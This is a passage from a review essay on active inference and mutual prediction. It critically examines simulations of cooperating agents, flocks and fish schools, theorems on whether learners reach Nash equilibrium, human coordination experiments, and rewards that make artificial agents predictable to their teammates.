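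The curiosity term probably matters too. Suppose three agents begin by thinking each of the others equally likely to cooperate or defect. With the order of payoffs stated in the paper, the group's average total payoff rises from 6 to 8 once one agent defects and two cooperate, which lowers the group's expected free energy by 2. But each agent also started with 0.69 nats of uncertainty about each of the other two, or about 4.2 nats across the group, which the curiosity term subtracted from the total. Once the agents can predict one another almost perfectly, they have almost nothing left to learn and there is almost nothing to subtract. The total therefore rises by about 2.2, despite the higher payoff. (The paper's table for two players has a different order of payoffs, but the total for three rises under either.) This makes a group's expected free energy a poor measure of its members' uncertainty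 about one another, because removing that uncertainty can raise it.

The payoffs then changed to those of a Stag Hunt, in which hunters do best by catching a stag together but can catch a hare alone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ran each version 50 times:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Two hunters, both needed for the stag | Most runs ended with both hunting the stag |
| Three hunters, any two enough | Every run ended with all three hunting the stag |
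| Three hunters, all needed | Every run ended with all three hunting hares |
| Three hunters, all needed, less to gain from hunting a hare while the others hunt the stag | Most runs ended with hares, some with the stag |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues find it somewhat paradoxical that all three agents cooperate when two are enough, but none does when all three are needed. Habits carried over from Chicken, where two agents cooperated and one defected, explain much of this. When two hunters are enough, the two cooperators already catch the stag, and the defector gains by joining them. When all three are needed, the two cooperators catch nothing while the third hunts hares, so they soon switch to hares too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also found that agents who played the two-hunter version first tended to keep hunting the stag when the rules changed to require all three.

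The group's total score is lower when everyone hunts the stag, but agents that each lowered their own score sometimes hunted hares instead. Lowering a joint score is therefore a different objective from each agent lowering its own, and it can produce different behaviour.

One run also shows that two agents can make each other's predictions wrong by acting on what they have learned. By the end of Chicken, agent i was defecting and agent j was cooperating, and each had learned to expect this of the other. When the payoffs changed, i expected j to cooperate and switched to the stag, while j expected i to defect and switched to hares. Each acted sensibly on an accurate record of the other's past behavior, but because both switched, neither record predicted the other's next move. For a while every outcome was about equally surprising, and then the agents settled on the stag. This could not happen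 to an agent learning about the weather, because its predictions don't change the weather. The dynamic is therefore new in a sense, although each agent follows the ordinary single-agent rule.

### Free-energy equilibria

Game theorists usually describe the point where such a process can settle as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In 2024 Hyland, Kulveit and others proposed a version for active inference, called free-energy equilibria. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the proposal makes each agent's predictions depend on what all the agents plan to do, and combines the Nash equilibrium with bounded rationality, the assumption that agents have limited ability to find the best action. It also suggests that cooperation could emerge when agents align their actions by jointly minimising free energy.

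In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by cooperating alone, but two players who minimised a joint quantity that included both payoffs would cooperate. A theory that derives cooperation from joint minimisation therefore has to explain why agents with separate payoffs would minimise anything jointly. They might care about each other, they might have made a binding agreement, or a designer might have built them to do so, but none of these follows from wanting to predict.

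### Can the group itself be an agent?

Some active inference theorists suggest that a group could minimise a joint quantity even if no member aims to, because the group is itself an agent. They define an agent's boundary by a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates a system from its surroundings. Once you know the state of the blanket, knowing more about the outside tells you nothing more about the inside. A cell's membrane is the usual example. The outside affects the inside through the blanket's sensory part, and the inside affects the outside through its active part. If a group has a blanket, these theorists can describe it as having its own generative model and minimising its own free energy.

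Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2024), in *As One and Many*, looked for such a model by studying a simulated group the way psychologists study a human subject. The group repeatedly chose among three slot machines, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other two 20% each. One agent passed the last result to between 4 and 100 internal agents. Each of these voted for a machine, and another agent turned the votes into the group's choice. The researchers then fitted an active inference model of a single agent to the group's choices and estimated its action precision, α. Like γ in the earlier formula, α sets how consistently an agent chooses the option it thinks best.

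When the internal agents were identical and the group picked each machine with a probability equal to its share of the vote, the group had the same α as its members. When the group always picked the machine with the most votes, its α was much higher. For example, suppose there are two machines and each of 101 voters independently picks the better one 60% of the time. A group that picks in proportion to the votes also picks the better machine 60% of the time, but a group that follows the majority picks it about 98% of the time. When the members had conflicting preferences, the group's α fell sharply because their votes cancelled out, so a group of decisive members could look like a single indecisive agent.

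So a group can be much easier or harder to predict than its members, depending on how it combines their choices. But this is weak evidence about mutual prediction, because the internal agents never observed one another. Waade and colleagues also specified the group's Markov blanket themselves and left open how a real group would acquire one. Their method can't always identify a unique model. For example, random choices could come from a group with low precision or one with no preference between the outcomes.

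### What a flock "knows"

In *What the flock knows that the birds do not* (Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo, 2025), the boundary is supposed to emerge from the agents' behaviour. The simulation places 100 birds on a ten-by-ten grid, each heading north, south, east or west. Each bird uses its eight neighbours to infer which way to head, and minimises only its own free energy. Over several steps, groups of birds end up heading the same way. The tendency to stay together comes from the birds' generative models, as in the earlier flocking simulations by Heins and colleagues. Here the models include explicit preferences for matching neighbours' headings, avoiding collisions and staying close.

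To find the flock's blanket, Maisto and colleagues link birds that have headed the same way and use a standard method to divide the network into two communities. Birds clearly in one community count as the flock's inside, birds clearly in the other count as its outside, and those nearest the dividing line, usually the closest 10% to 20%, count as the blanket. This kind of rule will find a blanket in almost any set of moving birds, and the researchers do not report checking whether the inside and outside are independent given the blanket. The colouring shows reasonably well which birds move together, but it does not establish that the flock is an agent.

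The study's more interesting result concerns information. A predator appears at a random place at step 5, when the birds are still disorganised, and again at step 35, when they have formed a large flock. Birds near it enter a "stress" state and scatter, and the stress spreads to their neighbours. The researchers asked how much the birds' headings reveal about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. For a pair of birds, they calculated the synergy, which with their definitions simplifies to:

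synergy = information from both headings together − information from the more informative heading alone

For example, suppose a predator is in the west whenever two birds have the same heading and in the east whenever their headings differ. If each bird is equally likely to head either way, you learn nothing about the predator from one bird's heading but can work out which side it is on from both, so the synergy is 1 bit.

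Across 1,000 simulations and all 4,950 pairs of birds, single headings carried no more information about the predator than expected by chance. Pairs of headings carried significant synergy about the later predator, and this extended to birds five squares apart but not seven. Synergy about the earlier predator was significant only between immediate neighbours.

Maisto and colleagues interpret this as implicit collective knowledge that individual birds lack. The measurements support a weaker claim. The researchers measured pairs of birds, so the results don't directly describe the flock as a whole. They also used only the birds' headings and left out the stress state, even though a bird can tell from it that a predator or a frightened neighbour is close. No bird in the simulation compares two distant headings to work out where the predator is. An outside observer could extract this information,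 but the study does not show that the flock uses it.

The flock also lost its alignment faster after the later attack, and Maisto and colleagues suggest this may reflect more efficient communication. But the birds were still becoming more aligned when the earlier attack came at step 5, which could have hidden the start of the disruption. It would be fairer to compare two flocks whose alignment had stopped changing, one well aligned and the other not.

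### A school of fish that infers without predicting

*Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) proposes a more specific account of what a group might infer. It is based on an earlier model of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. A fish in the model cannot tell which direction is darker. It just swims more slowly in the dark, keeps close to its neighbours and aligns with them. Schools of these fish still find and follow moving patches of shade.

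The differences in speed contain the information that each fish lacks. For two nearby fish, i and j:

difference in speed ≈ κ × θ × distance between them

Here θ is how quickly darkness increases along the line between the fish, and κ is how much a fish's speed changes with darkness. Suppose fish swim 5 units slower for each extra unit of darkness, and one fish is 4 units east of another and swimming 2 units slower. The eastern fish must then be somewhere 0.4 units darker, so darkness increases by about 0.1 per unit of distance towards the east. Comparing these two fish doesn't show how darkness changes from north to south, but adding a third fish to the north or south of their line would.

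Heins combines such differences across a simulated school into a probability distribution over the direction of darkness, as if the school had a belief. In schools of 64, the estimate was very close to the true direction, scoring 0.97 where 1 is perfect. In schools of 256, the score was 0.54, partly because the true direction varied across a large school. Shuffling speeds among nearby fish brought accuracy close to zero, so the estimate depends on which fish are swimming slowly.

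The school's belief was also too confident in larger groups. If its variance were accurate, the average squared error divided by that variance would be 1. In schools of 128, the ratio for local estimates was 2.98, so the errors were typically about 1.7 times as large as the belief implied. One reason is that neighbouring fish sample similar water, so treating their speeds as separate evidence counts some of the same information twice.

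An observer who can calculate a belief from the school's movements has not yet shown that the school has one, since weather forecasters can calculate tomorrow's rain from today's clouds without the clouds inferring anything. Heins proposes a stricter test:

C( F(s) ) ≈ B( C(s) )

Here s is the physical state of the school, F moves the school forward by one step, C maps that state to a belief, and B updates a belief by approximate Bayesian inference. You can let the fish swim and then read off the belief, or read off the belief first and then update it with the same evidence. If the two routes agree across many conditions, with C and B fixed in advance, the school's movements carry out the inference. Heins has not yet run this test, and calls the claim that the school performs inference a hypothesis.

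Even if the school passes, the result would give little support to the mutual account. The fish have no beliefs to update, do not predict one another and gain nothing from being predictable. The study therefore suggests that neither mutual uncertainty reduction nor individual prediction is needed for a group to behave as if it were inferring something.

### A proposed law of collective free energy

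Two 2026 preprints claim a general connection between individual and collective free energy. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents which each minimise their own free energy are implicitly playing a game, and that minimising a collective free energy leads them to an approximate Nash equilibrium. If this were true in general, there would be little difference between individual and joint objectives.

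The collective free energy is defined over coalitions, which are groups of agents that act together:

F(P) = average energy of a coalition − (1/β) × entropy of P

P gives each possible coalition a probability. A coalition's energy is the negative of the highest total payoff its members can achieve, and β sets how strongly the system favours low energy. The distribution that minimises F gives each coalition a probability proportional to exp(−β × energy). This is a standard result from statistical physics.

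The argument fails at the step to a Nash equilibrium. *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller version of the proof, which concludes that with N players nobody can gain more than N × ln 2 / β by changing their own behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player coalition gets a total of 6 by cooperating, and a player acting alone can get at most 4. At β = 100, the full coalition forms almost every time and both players cooperate. According to the proof, neither could then gain more than about 0.014 by defecting, but a player who defects gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. The proof limits how much the coalition's total can improve and treats this as a limit on one player's gain, even though a defector gains while reducing the total from 6 to 4.

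The preprints also predict that an agent's influence on its group first rises and then falls as its senses become more precise. Bouchaffra and colleagues report finding this pattern in neural, biological and artificial systems, but all three tests are mathematical models, with no recordings of neurons or fish. In the neural model, each agent's hidden state is independent of the others', so you can't learn anything about one agent from another. The researchers also subtract a penalty that grows with the square of precision, and they chose its form "after tuning". The predicted fall comes entirely from this penalty, because influence in their formula would otherwise always rise with precision. The printed formula peaks at a precision of about 3.2, but they report a peak at 0.71.

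The companion preprint does use real data, from vehicles at Swiss roundabouts. The researchers added noise to the recorded positions and measured how much each vehicle contributed to predicting the traffic. This contribution peaked at a precision of about 4.1, within a tested range of 0.5 to 5. But the recordings were fixed, so no driver could react to being predicted. The introduction lists spontaneous self-organisation at the peak as a proved result, but a later passage describes it as a hypothesis for future work. Neither preprint gives good reason to think individual and collective uncertainty minimisation coincide.

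### What result would settle the dispute

An experiment could separate the three objectives by creating a situation where they lead to different choices. Suppose that in each round Amelia picks one of two shapes and Bob tries to guess which. Bob then makes a choice of his own, and Amelia tries to guess it. Correct guesses do not affect their pay. Before each round, Amelia can give up a few pence to show Bob her choice.

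In one version, seeing Amelia's choice makes Bob's next move more regular, so showing it helps her predict him. An agent with any of the three aims might pay to show it. In another, Amelia never sees what Bob does and has nothing to guess, so she would have no reason to pay if she cared only about her own uncertainty. In a third, seeing her choice makes Bob's moves less regular. An agent who cared about the total would pay as long as Bob's uncertainty fell by more than Amelia's rose, and one who cared only about Bob's uncertainty would pay even if Amelia's rose by more than his fell.

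If people paid only when it made Bob easier to predict, the single-agent view would be enough to explain why they make themselves predictable. If they kept paying when they could learn nothing from him, that would be evidence for the mutual account, in which people also aim to reduce Bob's uncertainty. The experiment would need many rounds, because people may bring habits from ordinary life, where surprising someone usually has consequences. Such a habit should weaken as Amelia learns that Bob's reactions never reach her, while a wish to be predictable for Bob's sake should last.

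A Stag Hunt would be a less decisive test. People might hunt the stag where simulated agents ended up with hares because they are minimising a joint uncertainty, or because they want the others to eat well. Comparing live partners with recordings would not settle the matter either, because two people who adapt to each other will behave differently from a person following a recording, even if each is only trying to reduce their own uncertainty.

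## Do agents that learn about one another settle down?

Whatever Amelia and Bob are each trying to minimise, each one's learning changes what the other has to learn. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' agents recovered after both switched at once, but there is no general guarantee that learners will settle. The mutual account works only if they do, because a convention depends on expectations that eventually stop shifting.

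### Beliefs that leave room for the truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives the most encouraging result. In its model, players repeat a game forever. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. If the beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually follow, each player's predictions become accurate in the long run, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

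A strategy here is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history. "Copy your partner's last move" is a strategy, and so is "count your partner's moves and reply to the more common one". Bob's actions may change every day as he learns, but the rule by which he learns stays the same, so Amelia only has to find out which rule he is following.

She can do this only if her beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the rule Bob is really following. Suppose Bob copies Amelia's last move in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Amelia initially gives this rule a probability of 1%, and gives the other 99% to his tossing a coin each round. A coin-tosser would match her previous move half the time, so every round in which Bob copies her doubles the odds in favour of the copying rule. After 10 such rounds she is 91% sure of it, and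 after 14, more than 99%. If she had started at zero, no amount of evidence would have raised the probability.

Her predictions also become accurate only for situations that occur. If she and Bob always cooperate, she may never learn how he would react if she defected.

### A game in which someone keeps predicting badly

*On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) reaches a much less encouraging conclusion and illustrates it with the game of matching pennies. Amelia and Bob each put down a penny, showing heads or tails. Amelia wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal probabilities. Neither can then predict the other's next coin, but each can correctly predict the probabilities, which is all Foster and Young mean by prediction.

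In the next version of the game, the prize is no longer a dollar but an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fall. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize, so they have to learn this from the coins alone. In the simplest case, each player thinks only about the next round.

Suppose Bob seems to be alternating, and Amelia expects tails next, so her best reply is tails. If Bob predicts well, he foresees this and plays heads, which makes her prediction wrong. Whenever both players have a definite best choice, at least one has predicted wrongly, because no pair of definite choices suits them both. For both to predict well, at least one must be about to choose at random.

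But a player who strictly maximises payoffs chooses at random only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same. Suppose Bob's tastes make them equal only if Amelia plays heads with a probability of 0.41372..., with infinitely many decimals. Bob would then choose at random only if he forecast exactly that number. There are only finitely many forecasts he could have reached by any given round, while his tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance of an exact match is zero. So in practice both players always have a definite best choice, and at least one of them is always predicting badly.

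Foster and Young prove a version of this for players who plan ahead, whatever method they use to learn from observed actions. The proof starts from a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives some probability to every action. It adds small random amounts to the payoffs, which each player sees only for themselves. A player learns to predict if:

average of (p − q)² over all rounds so far → 0

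Here p is the probability that the player forecasts for an opponent's action, and q is the actual probability that the opponent chooses it. For almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. A player can still predict well in some rounds, but the average error doesn't fall to zero.

The two theorems are compatible because Kalai and Lehrer's applies only to beliefs that contain a grain of truth. In Foster and Young's games, at least one player's beliefs almost always lack it. For example, each player might assume that the other plays heads with some fixed probability and try to estimate it. A player with this belief has a definite best choice in every round, sometimes heads and sometimes tails, so neither player is doing what the other thinks possible. Foster and Young credit John Nachbar with the general argument that plausible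 beliefs tend to fail in this way.

The theorem has limited bearing on the mutual account, because Bob gains by being unpredictable in matching pennies, while the mutual account is mainly about people who gain by being predictable. Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game whose payoffs are changed by normally distributed amounts, where there is always some chance that prediction fails. That chance exists because a large enough change can turn any game into one like matching pennies, but the extension doesn't show that such a change is likely. The proof also assumes that players never choose at random between options that are only almost equal, and few people are that exact.

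### Two diners who never meet

Learners who share interests may also fail to settle. In fictitious play, a learning rule, each player assumes that the other will choose each action as often as they have in the past, and picks the best reply. Suppose A and B in the restaurant game both learn this way. They care only about eating together, but they start with slightly different expectations, which the rule represents as starting counts. In each pair of counts below, the first is for Luigi's and the second is for Fabio's.

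| Evening | A's count of B's visits | A goes to | B's count of A's visits | B goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.5 | Fabio's | 1.5, 1 | Luigi's |
| 2 | 2, 1.5 | Luigi's | 1.5, 2 | Fabio's |
| 3 | 2, 2.5 | Fabio's | 2.5, 2 | Luigi's |
| 4 | 3, 2.5 | Luigi's | 2.5, 3 | Fabio's |

Each evening they miss each other, and each then goes where the other has just been, so the cycle never ends. Their forecasts approach 50/50, which matches how often each visits each restaurant. Those are also the odds in the equilibrium where both choose at random, but in that equilibrium they would meet half the time, and here they never meet. Foster and Young make a similar point about matching pennies, where fictitious play brings the players' average behaviour to equilibrium even though they don't learn to predict each other. An observer who looked only at averages would wrongly conclude that the players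 had settled.

A smarter model helps only if one of them adopts it first. If only A notices that B is alternating, she can go where he will be next. If both notice on the same evening, each goes where the other would have gone, and they miss each other again.

The cycle ends if one agent learns more slowly than the other. Suppose B starts with counts of 15 and 10 instead of 1.5 and 1, so that he has the same initial leaning but one evening hardly changes it. They still miss each other on the first evening, but on the second A switches to Luigi's while B goes there again, and from then on they always meet.

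Forgetting, combined with chance, can also end the misses. Suppose each person remembers only the last two evenings and picks one of them at random as a guide. After the first two misses, they have an even chance of meeting. Sooner or later they will eat at the same place two evenings running. After that they remember no other place, so they stay. Young's 1993 model of conventions uses random samples of a limited record in a similar way.

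### Two people tapping together

People who adapt to each other at the same time do not usually get stuck like this. In a study by Konvalinka, Vuust and colleagues (2010), *Follow you, follow me*, pairs of people tried to keep a given beat by tapping. Each person heard a computer metronome, their own taps or their partner's. *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* reports that people synchronised equally well with the predictable but unresponsive metronome and with a less predictable but responsive partner.

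When each person heard only the other's taps, neither led. Their intervals between taps were negatively correlated at the same moment and positively correlated one tap later. If one person left a long gap, the other tended to leave a long gap next.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that after each tap, one person corrects a share a of the time gap between them and the other corrects a share b. Then:

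new gap = (1 − a − b) × old gap

Suppose one person taps 20 milliseconds late. If each person corrects half the gap, the late one shortens the next interval by 10 milliseconds, the other lengthens theirs by 10, and they tap together. They also tap together if only one of them corrects the whole gap. But if both correct the whole gap, the late person becomes 20 milliseconds early, and they keep swapping who is early and who is late. The pair settles as long as the fractions they correct, a and b, add up to more than 0 and less than 2. Mutual adaptation therefore works if both people correct a little less than the whole gap, but not if each reacts as if the other won't adjust.

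The same rule produces both correlations. One person shortens an interval while the other lengthens theirs, and a long interval by one leads to a longer one by the other at the next tap. A tapper using this rule keeps a beat and reacts to the last gap, without predicting what the partner will do. The correlations are therefore good evidence that people adapt to each other, but weaker evidence that they predict each other. *Follow you, follow me* nevertheless has "continuous mutual prediction" in its subtitle, and *Unintentional Interpersonal Synchronization Represented as a Reciprocal Visuo-Postural Feedback System* argues that people cannot follow a partner's actions without predicting them.

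### Making oneself easier to follow

Two people can't continuously correct their timing when they have to act together just once, without a beat to follow. Vesper, van der Wel and colleagues (2011) studied this case in *Making oneself predictable*. Each member of a pair chose between two keys, and the pair tried to press at the same time in two experiments and in close succession in a third. In all three, people's timing varied less than when they did the task alone, and pairs whose timing varied less coordinated better.

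Some of this improvement is arithmetic. If two people's response times vary independently with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 57. If both people reduce their standard deviation to 30, the gap's falls to about 42, even if neither predicts anything. But Vesper and colleagues did not find the same link in pairs who did separate tasks side by side, so the link seems to depend on people trying to coordinate.

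Other researchers have found that people adjust their movements to what a partner can see. In their study, pairs of people had to tap the same target, but only one of them, the leader, knew which it was. Leaders lifted their hands higher than necessary and varied the height with the target's distance, which made the targets easier to tell apart. They did this only when the follower could see the whole movement. Independent observers could also use the height to predict the target.

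These experiments are more direct evidence than the tapping study that people make themselves predictable. They don't establish why people do this, because both partners also wanted to succeed at the task. Whatever the reason, steady behavior helps a pair settle because it gives the partner less change to adapt to.

### A misunderstanding that lasts

A pair can also settle on the wrong thing. Medrano and Sajid (2024), in *A broken duet*, simulate a listener who mistakes "sheep" for "ship" because of the speaker's accent. Like Friston and Frith's songbirds, the two agents have models based on a Lorenz system. But Medrano and Sajid chose settings that split the system into two regions, one for each word. The speaker starts in one region and the listener in the other, and neither ever crosses over by itself.

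The listener hears only:

sound = 0.5y + z

The system has three variables, x, y and z. The value of x clearly separates the two words but does not affect the sound. y separates them only partly, and z doesn't separate them at all. The sound therefore contains only a little evidence about the word.

Medrano and Sajid varied the listener's confidence in its model of how the speech unfolds (internal precision) and in its predictions of the sound (external precision).

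| Internal precision | External precision | Where the listener ended up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The speaker's word |
| About 55 | 1 | The speaker's word |
| 1 | About 55 | The wrong word |
| About 55 | About 55 | The wrong word |

In both failures, the listener still predicted the sound accurately. Plausibly, a listener who gives the sound so much weight can match it by adjusting details within the wrong region, which leaves little error to move the listener out of that region. So two people who seldom surprise each other may still misunderstand each other. Over a wider range of settings, changing internal precision alone made little difference. High external precision greatly increased the listener's errors about the speaker's internal state, though less so in some cases where internal precision was also high.

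Medrano and Sajid compare the listener with high external precision to a native speaker who has rigid expectations about pronunciation, and the more flexible listener to a non-native speaker. They did not test the comparison on real conversations, and every run in the table began from the same two starting points. The speaker also produces the same stream of sound whatever the listener does, so the simulation can't show whether two agents who both adapted would clear up the misunderstanding. Medrano and Sajid suggest that future models let both agents adjust their precision until they synchronise.

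The two agents' models have the same equations, but that isn't enough for generalised synchrony when the model allows more than one outcome, as with the drivers at the crossing.

### Partners who predict alike

Similar models seem to help people synchronise. Heggli, Konvalinka and colleagues tested this with 11 pairs of highly skilled musicians in *Musical interaction is influenced by underlying predictive models and musical expertise* (2019). Both members of a pair always tapped evenly at the same rate, but each imagined the taps as part of a rhythm, which was either the same as their partner's or different. Pairs with different rhythms synchronised significantly worse at the start of a trial but quickly recovered. Because the researchers chose the rhythms, this is fairly good evidence that the mismatch caused the difficulty and that people can overcome it by adapting.

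Musicians differ in the tempos they prefer when playing alone. *Temporal coordination between performing musicians* (2011) compared these preferences between duet partners. Partners with similar preferences synchronised better and adapted to each other's timing.

In *Successful coordination emerges from aligned self-predictions in a dynamic motor interaction*, Putra and Kano (2026) studied a less regular task, in which two people took turns hitting a ball against a wall. The final data covered 70 people in 64 pairs. People returned about 91% of balls alone and 85% with a partner. The researchers used the partners' solo scores to estimate how well each pair should do, then looked for what distinguished the pairs that did better than expected.

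Eye-tracking glasses recorded where players looked as they anticipated the ball's bounce on the wall. The best predictor of a pair's success was how similar the partners' errors were when they anticipated the results of their own shots in solo play. The next best was how few corrective eye movements they made. Together, these two measures correctly classified 75% of pairs as above or below expectation. Differences in skill, age and social closeness were much less informative. Putra and Kano suggest that partners with similar predictions coordinate well because each behaves as the other implicitly expects. This fits Friston and Frith's idea that each brain predicts what it would do itself.

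The 75% figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the two measures after comparing all 38 on the same pairs. With only 64 pairs, it is also uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way. Some people played with their partner before they played alone, so playing together may have made their predictions more alike.

### Leaders, teachers and short memories

In the restaurant game, A and B met as soon as one of them learned more slowly. Something similar happens when people take different roles. *CONVERGENCE* (2012) describes an experiment on repeated games in which some players became teachers, choosing actions to influence their opponents' beliefs and so leading play to a more favourable outcome. A teacher has to act consistently for long enough that the other player can learn the pattern.

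Experiments on joint action have also found that a leader and a follower can coordinate as well as two people who predict each other can. This was true when the roles followed from who could perceive whose actions, but not when the experimenters assigned the roles arbitrarily.

A further hint comes from *Symbolic dynamics of joint brain states during dyadic coordination* (Lima Dias Pinto, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which tracked patterns of connectivity in both partners' brains while they coordinated their movements. In syncopation, where the partners' movements alternate, the joint patterns were much less stable when both partners adapted than when one led and the other followed. But a pair whose brain states change often may still be coordinating well.

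People may also come to learn more slowly over time without taking on roles. According to Yuan and colleagues, people learn fastest at the start of a repeated game, when they are least certain about the other player. As both players' learning slows, the behavior each is learning about changes less.

Slow learning is a drawback when the other person has really changed. Suppose Bob has kept left 100 times and then switches to the right. If Amelia counts everything she has seen, she needs another 100 encounters before she has seen left and right equally often. If she remembers only the last five, right becomes more common after three. But three odd moves could also make her abandon a good convention. The language-model agents in Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game saw only their last five interactions and still reached consensus, which shows that a long memory isn't necessary to reach it.

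*Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* describes a more selective kind of forgetting. Each player holds a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, frequently tests it against the opponent's recent actions, and replaces it if it fails. With suitable settings, the players are close to an equilibrium nearly all the time, whatever the game. Foster and Young's impossibility result doesn't apply to them because they are only almost rational. Their choices need only be close to the best available, so they can choose at random without being exactly indifferent between their options.

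Differences in learning speed help less when interests conflict. If Bob learns slowly in matching pennies and plays heads 60% of the time, Amelia can play heads every round and win 60% of them. Bob then has a reason to learn faster or disguise his habit, and both players start adjusting to each other again. In the restaurant example, by contrast, B loses nothing when A works out where he eats, so he has no reason to learn faster.

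## Does predictability lead to good norms or only to stable ones?

Learners may settle on an arrangement that is bad for some or all of them. Defenders of the mutual account can say that people who predict each other well are better able to cooperate. Critics answer that a wish to be predictable protects whatever people already expect, good or bad. Theriault and colleagues partly agree, since they think people will put up with a bad arrangement as long as it is stable.

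### Three games with a price on surprise

The dispute becomes clearer if we add the wish to be predictable to some familiar games. Suppose a player loses k points whenever she acts against what the other player expects:

utility = payoff − k (if the action is unexpected)

This k is the loss from surprising someone, whereas the k in Bicchieri's formula measures how much a player cares about a norm.

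In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Amelia and Bob each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each also loses k for acting against the other's expectation, and k is larger the more they want to be predictable. If they expect each other to cooperate, Amelia gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − k by defecting, so she has no reason to defect once k is at least 2, and neither does Bob. If they expect each other to defect, Amelia gets 1 by defecting and −k by cooperating, so she defects at every k. A strong wish to be predictable can therefore keep cooperation going, but it also makes mutual defection harder to leave.

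The same wish to be predictable can also keep an unfair arrangement in place. Suppose both players expect Amelia to cooperate and Bob to defect. Amelia gets 0 by cooperating and 1 − k by defecting, so she keeps cooperating once k reaches 1. Bob gets 5 and has no reason to change. Keeping Amelia a victim therefore takes a weaker wish to be predictable than keeping two people cooperating.

In a Stag Hunt, suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt the stag together, a hunter who goes after it alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hares always gets 3. Amelia thinks Bob will hunt the stag with probability p, and she loses k if she acts against his expectation of her. If he expects her to hunt hares, hunting the stag is worth 4p − k to her, so she switches only if p is at least (3 + k)/4. If he expects her to hunt the stag, she stays with it as long as p is at least (3 − k)/4.

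| Cost of surprising the other (k) | Confidence needed to switch from hare to stag | Confidence needed to stay with the stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| More than 1 | She never switches | Less than 50% |

Both hunters would be better off hunting stag, but their wish to be predictable delays the switch. If they had started out hunting stag, the same wish would protect that arrangement just as well.

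In matching pennies, predictability hurts only one side. The loser gives the winner one point, and Amelia wins if the coins match. She expects Bob to play heads, so she plays heads herself. Bob gets −1 if he does as she expects and 1 − k if he switches to tails, where k is the number of points he loses by defying her expectation. If k is 2 or more, he gains nothing by switching, so he stays predictable and keeps losing.

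People do not usually behave like Bob. Yuan and colleagues describe players in such conflicts as hiding their own intentions while trying to work out their opponents'. The aversion to surprising someone is therefore probably much weaker when that person is an opponent. Theriault and colleagues do not estimate how strong this aversion is relative to ordinary payoffs, so the examples show what a wish to be predictable could do, but not how often it is strong enough to do it.

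### Agents rewarded for meeting expectations

Researchers have given artificial agents something close to this wish. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ELIGN*, trained agents with a reward for "expectation alignment" on top of the reward for their task:

total reward = task reward − β × average gap between what happens next and what neighbours would predict

Here β sets how much weight alignment gets. An agent has no access to a neighbour's model, so it applies its own instead to the part of the scene that both can see. The model is agent-neutral because the same predictions serve for the agent and everyone near it.

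The reward differs from the cost k because the model receives the agent's action as an input and predicts what the agent will observe afterwards. An agent therefore loses reward when its action has an effect that the model did not predict. It loses nothing for choosing an action its neighbours did not expect if the consequences are easy to predict.

Ma and colleagues tested the reward in five tasks in a simple two-dimensional world and one in simulated football. They compared it with the task reward alone and with the task reward plus one of two curiosity rewards. In tasks with opponents, they also tried the opposite of alignment, rewarding agents for being hard for opponents to predict. The table gives the average task reward over five training runs, and each row shows only the better of the two curiosity results. The reward scale differs between tasks.

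| Task | Task reward only | Curiosity | Predictable to team | Unpredictable to opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents cover three goals | 139 | 134 | 141 | – |
| Four agents of two sizes and speeds cover four goals | 284 | 286 | 312 | – |
| Hide the right goal from an opponent | 94 | 85 | 102 | 92 |
| Escape from predators | −4.7 | −3.6 | −7.7 | −2.5 |
| Keep opponents away from a goal | 4.6 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 19.5 |
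| Football, three attackers | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

Being predictable to teammates helped in some tasks, but several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In the first task, the advantage over agents with only the task reward was 2 points, with standard errors of 8 and 14. Agents in that task scored higher, at 156, when they matched only their own predictions and ignored their teammates' point of view. That result fits the single-agent view at least as well as the mutual account.

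In three of the four competitive tasks, the agents that tried to be unpredictable to opponents did best. Ma and colleagues avoided the trap in matching pennies by reversing the reward, but they had to tell the agents who their opponents were. A person who wants to be predictable has to work out who their opponents are.

Alignment also helped agents divide up their work. When Ma and colleagues started the agents at equal distances from all the goals, those with the alignment reward predicted which goals their teammates would cover and went to the others, while agents without it headed for the same goal. On average, agents with the alignment reward also worked better with partners from other training runs than agents with only the task reward did.

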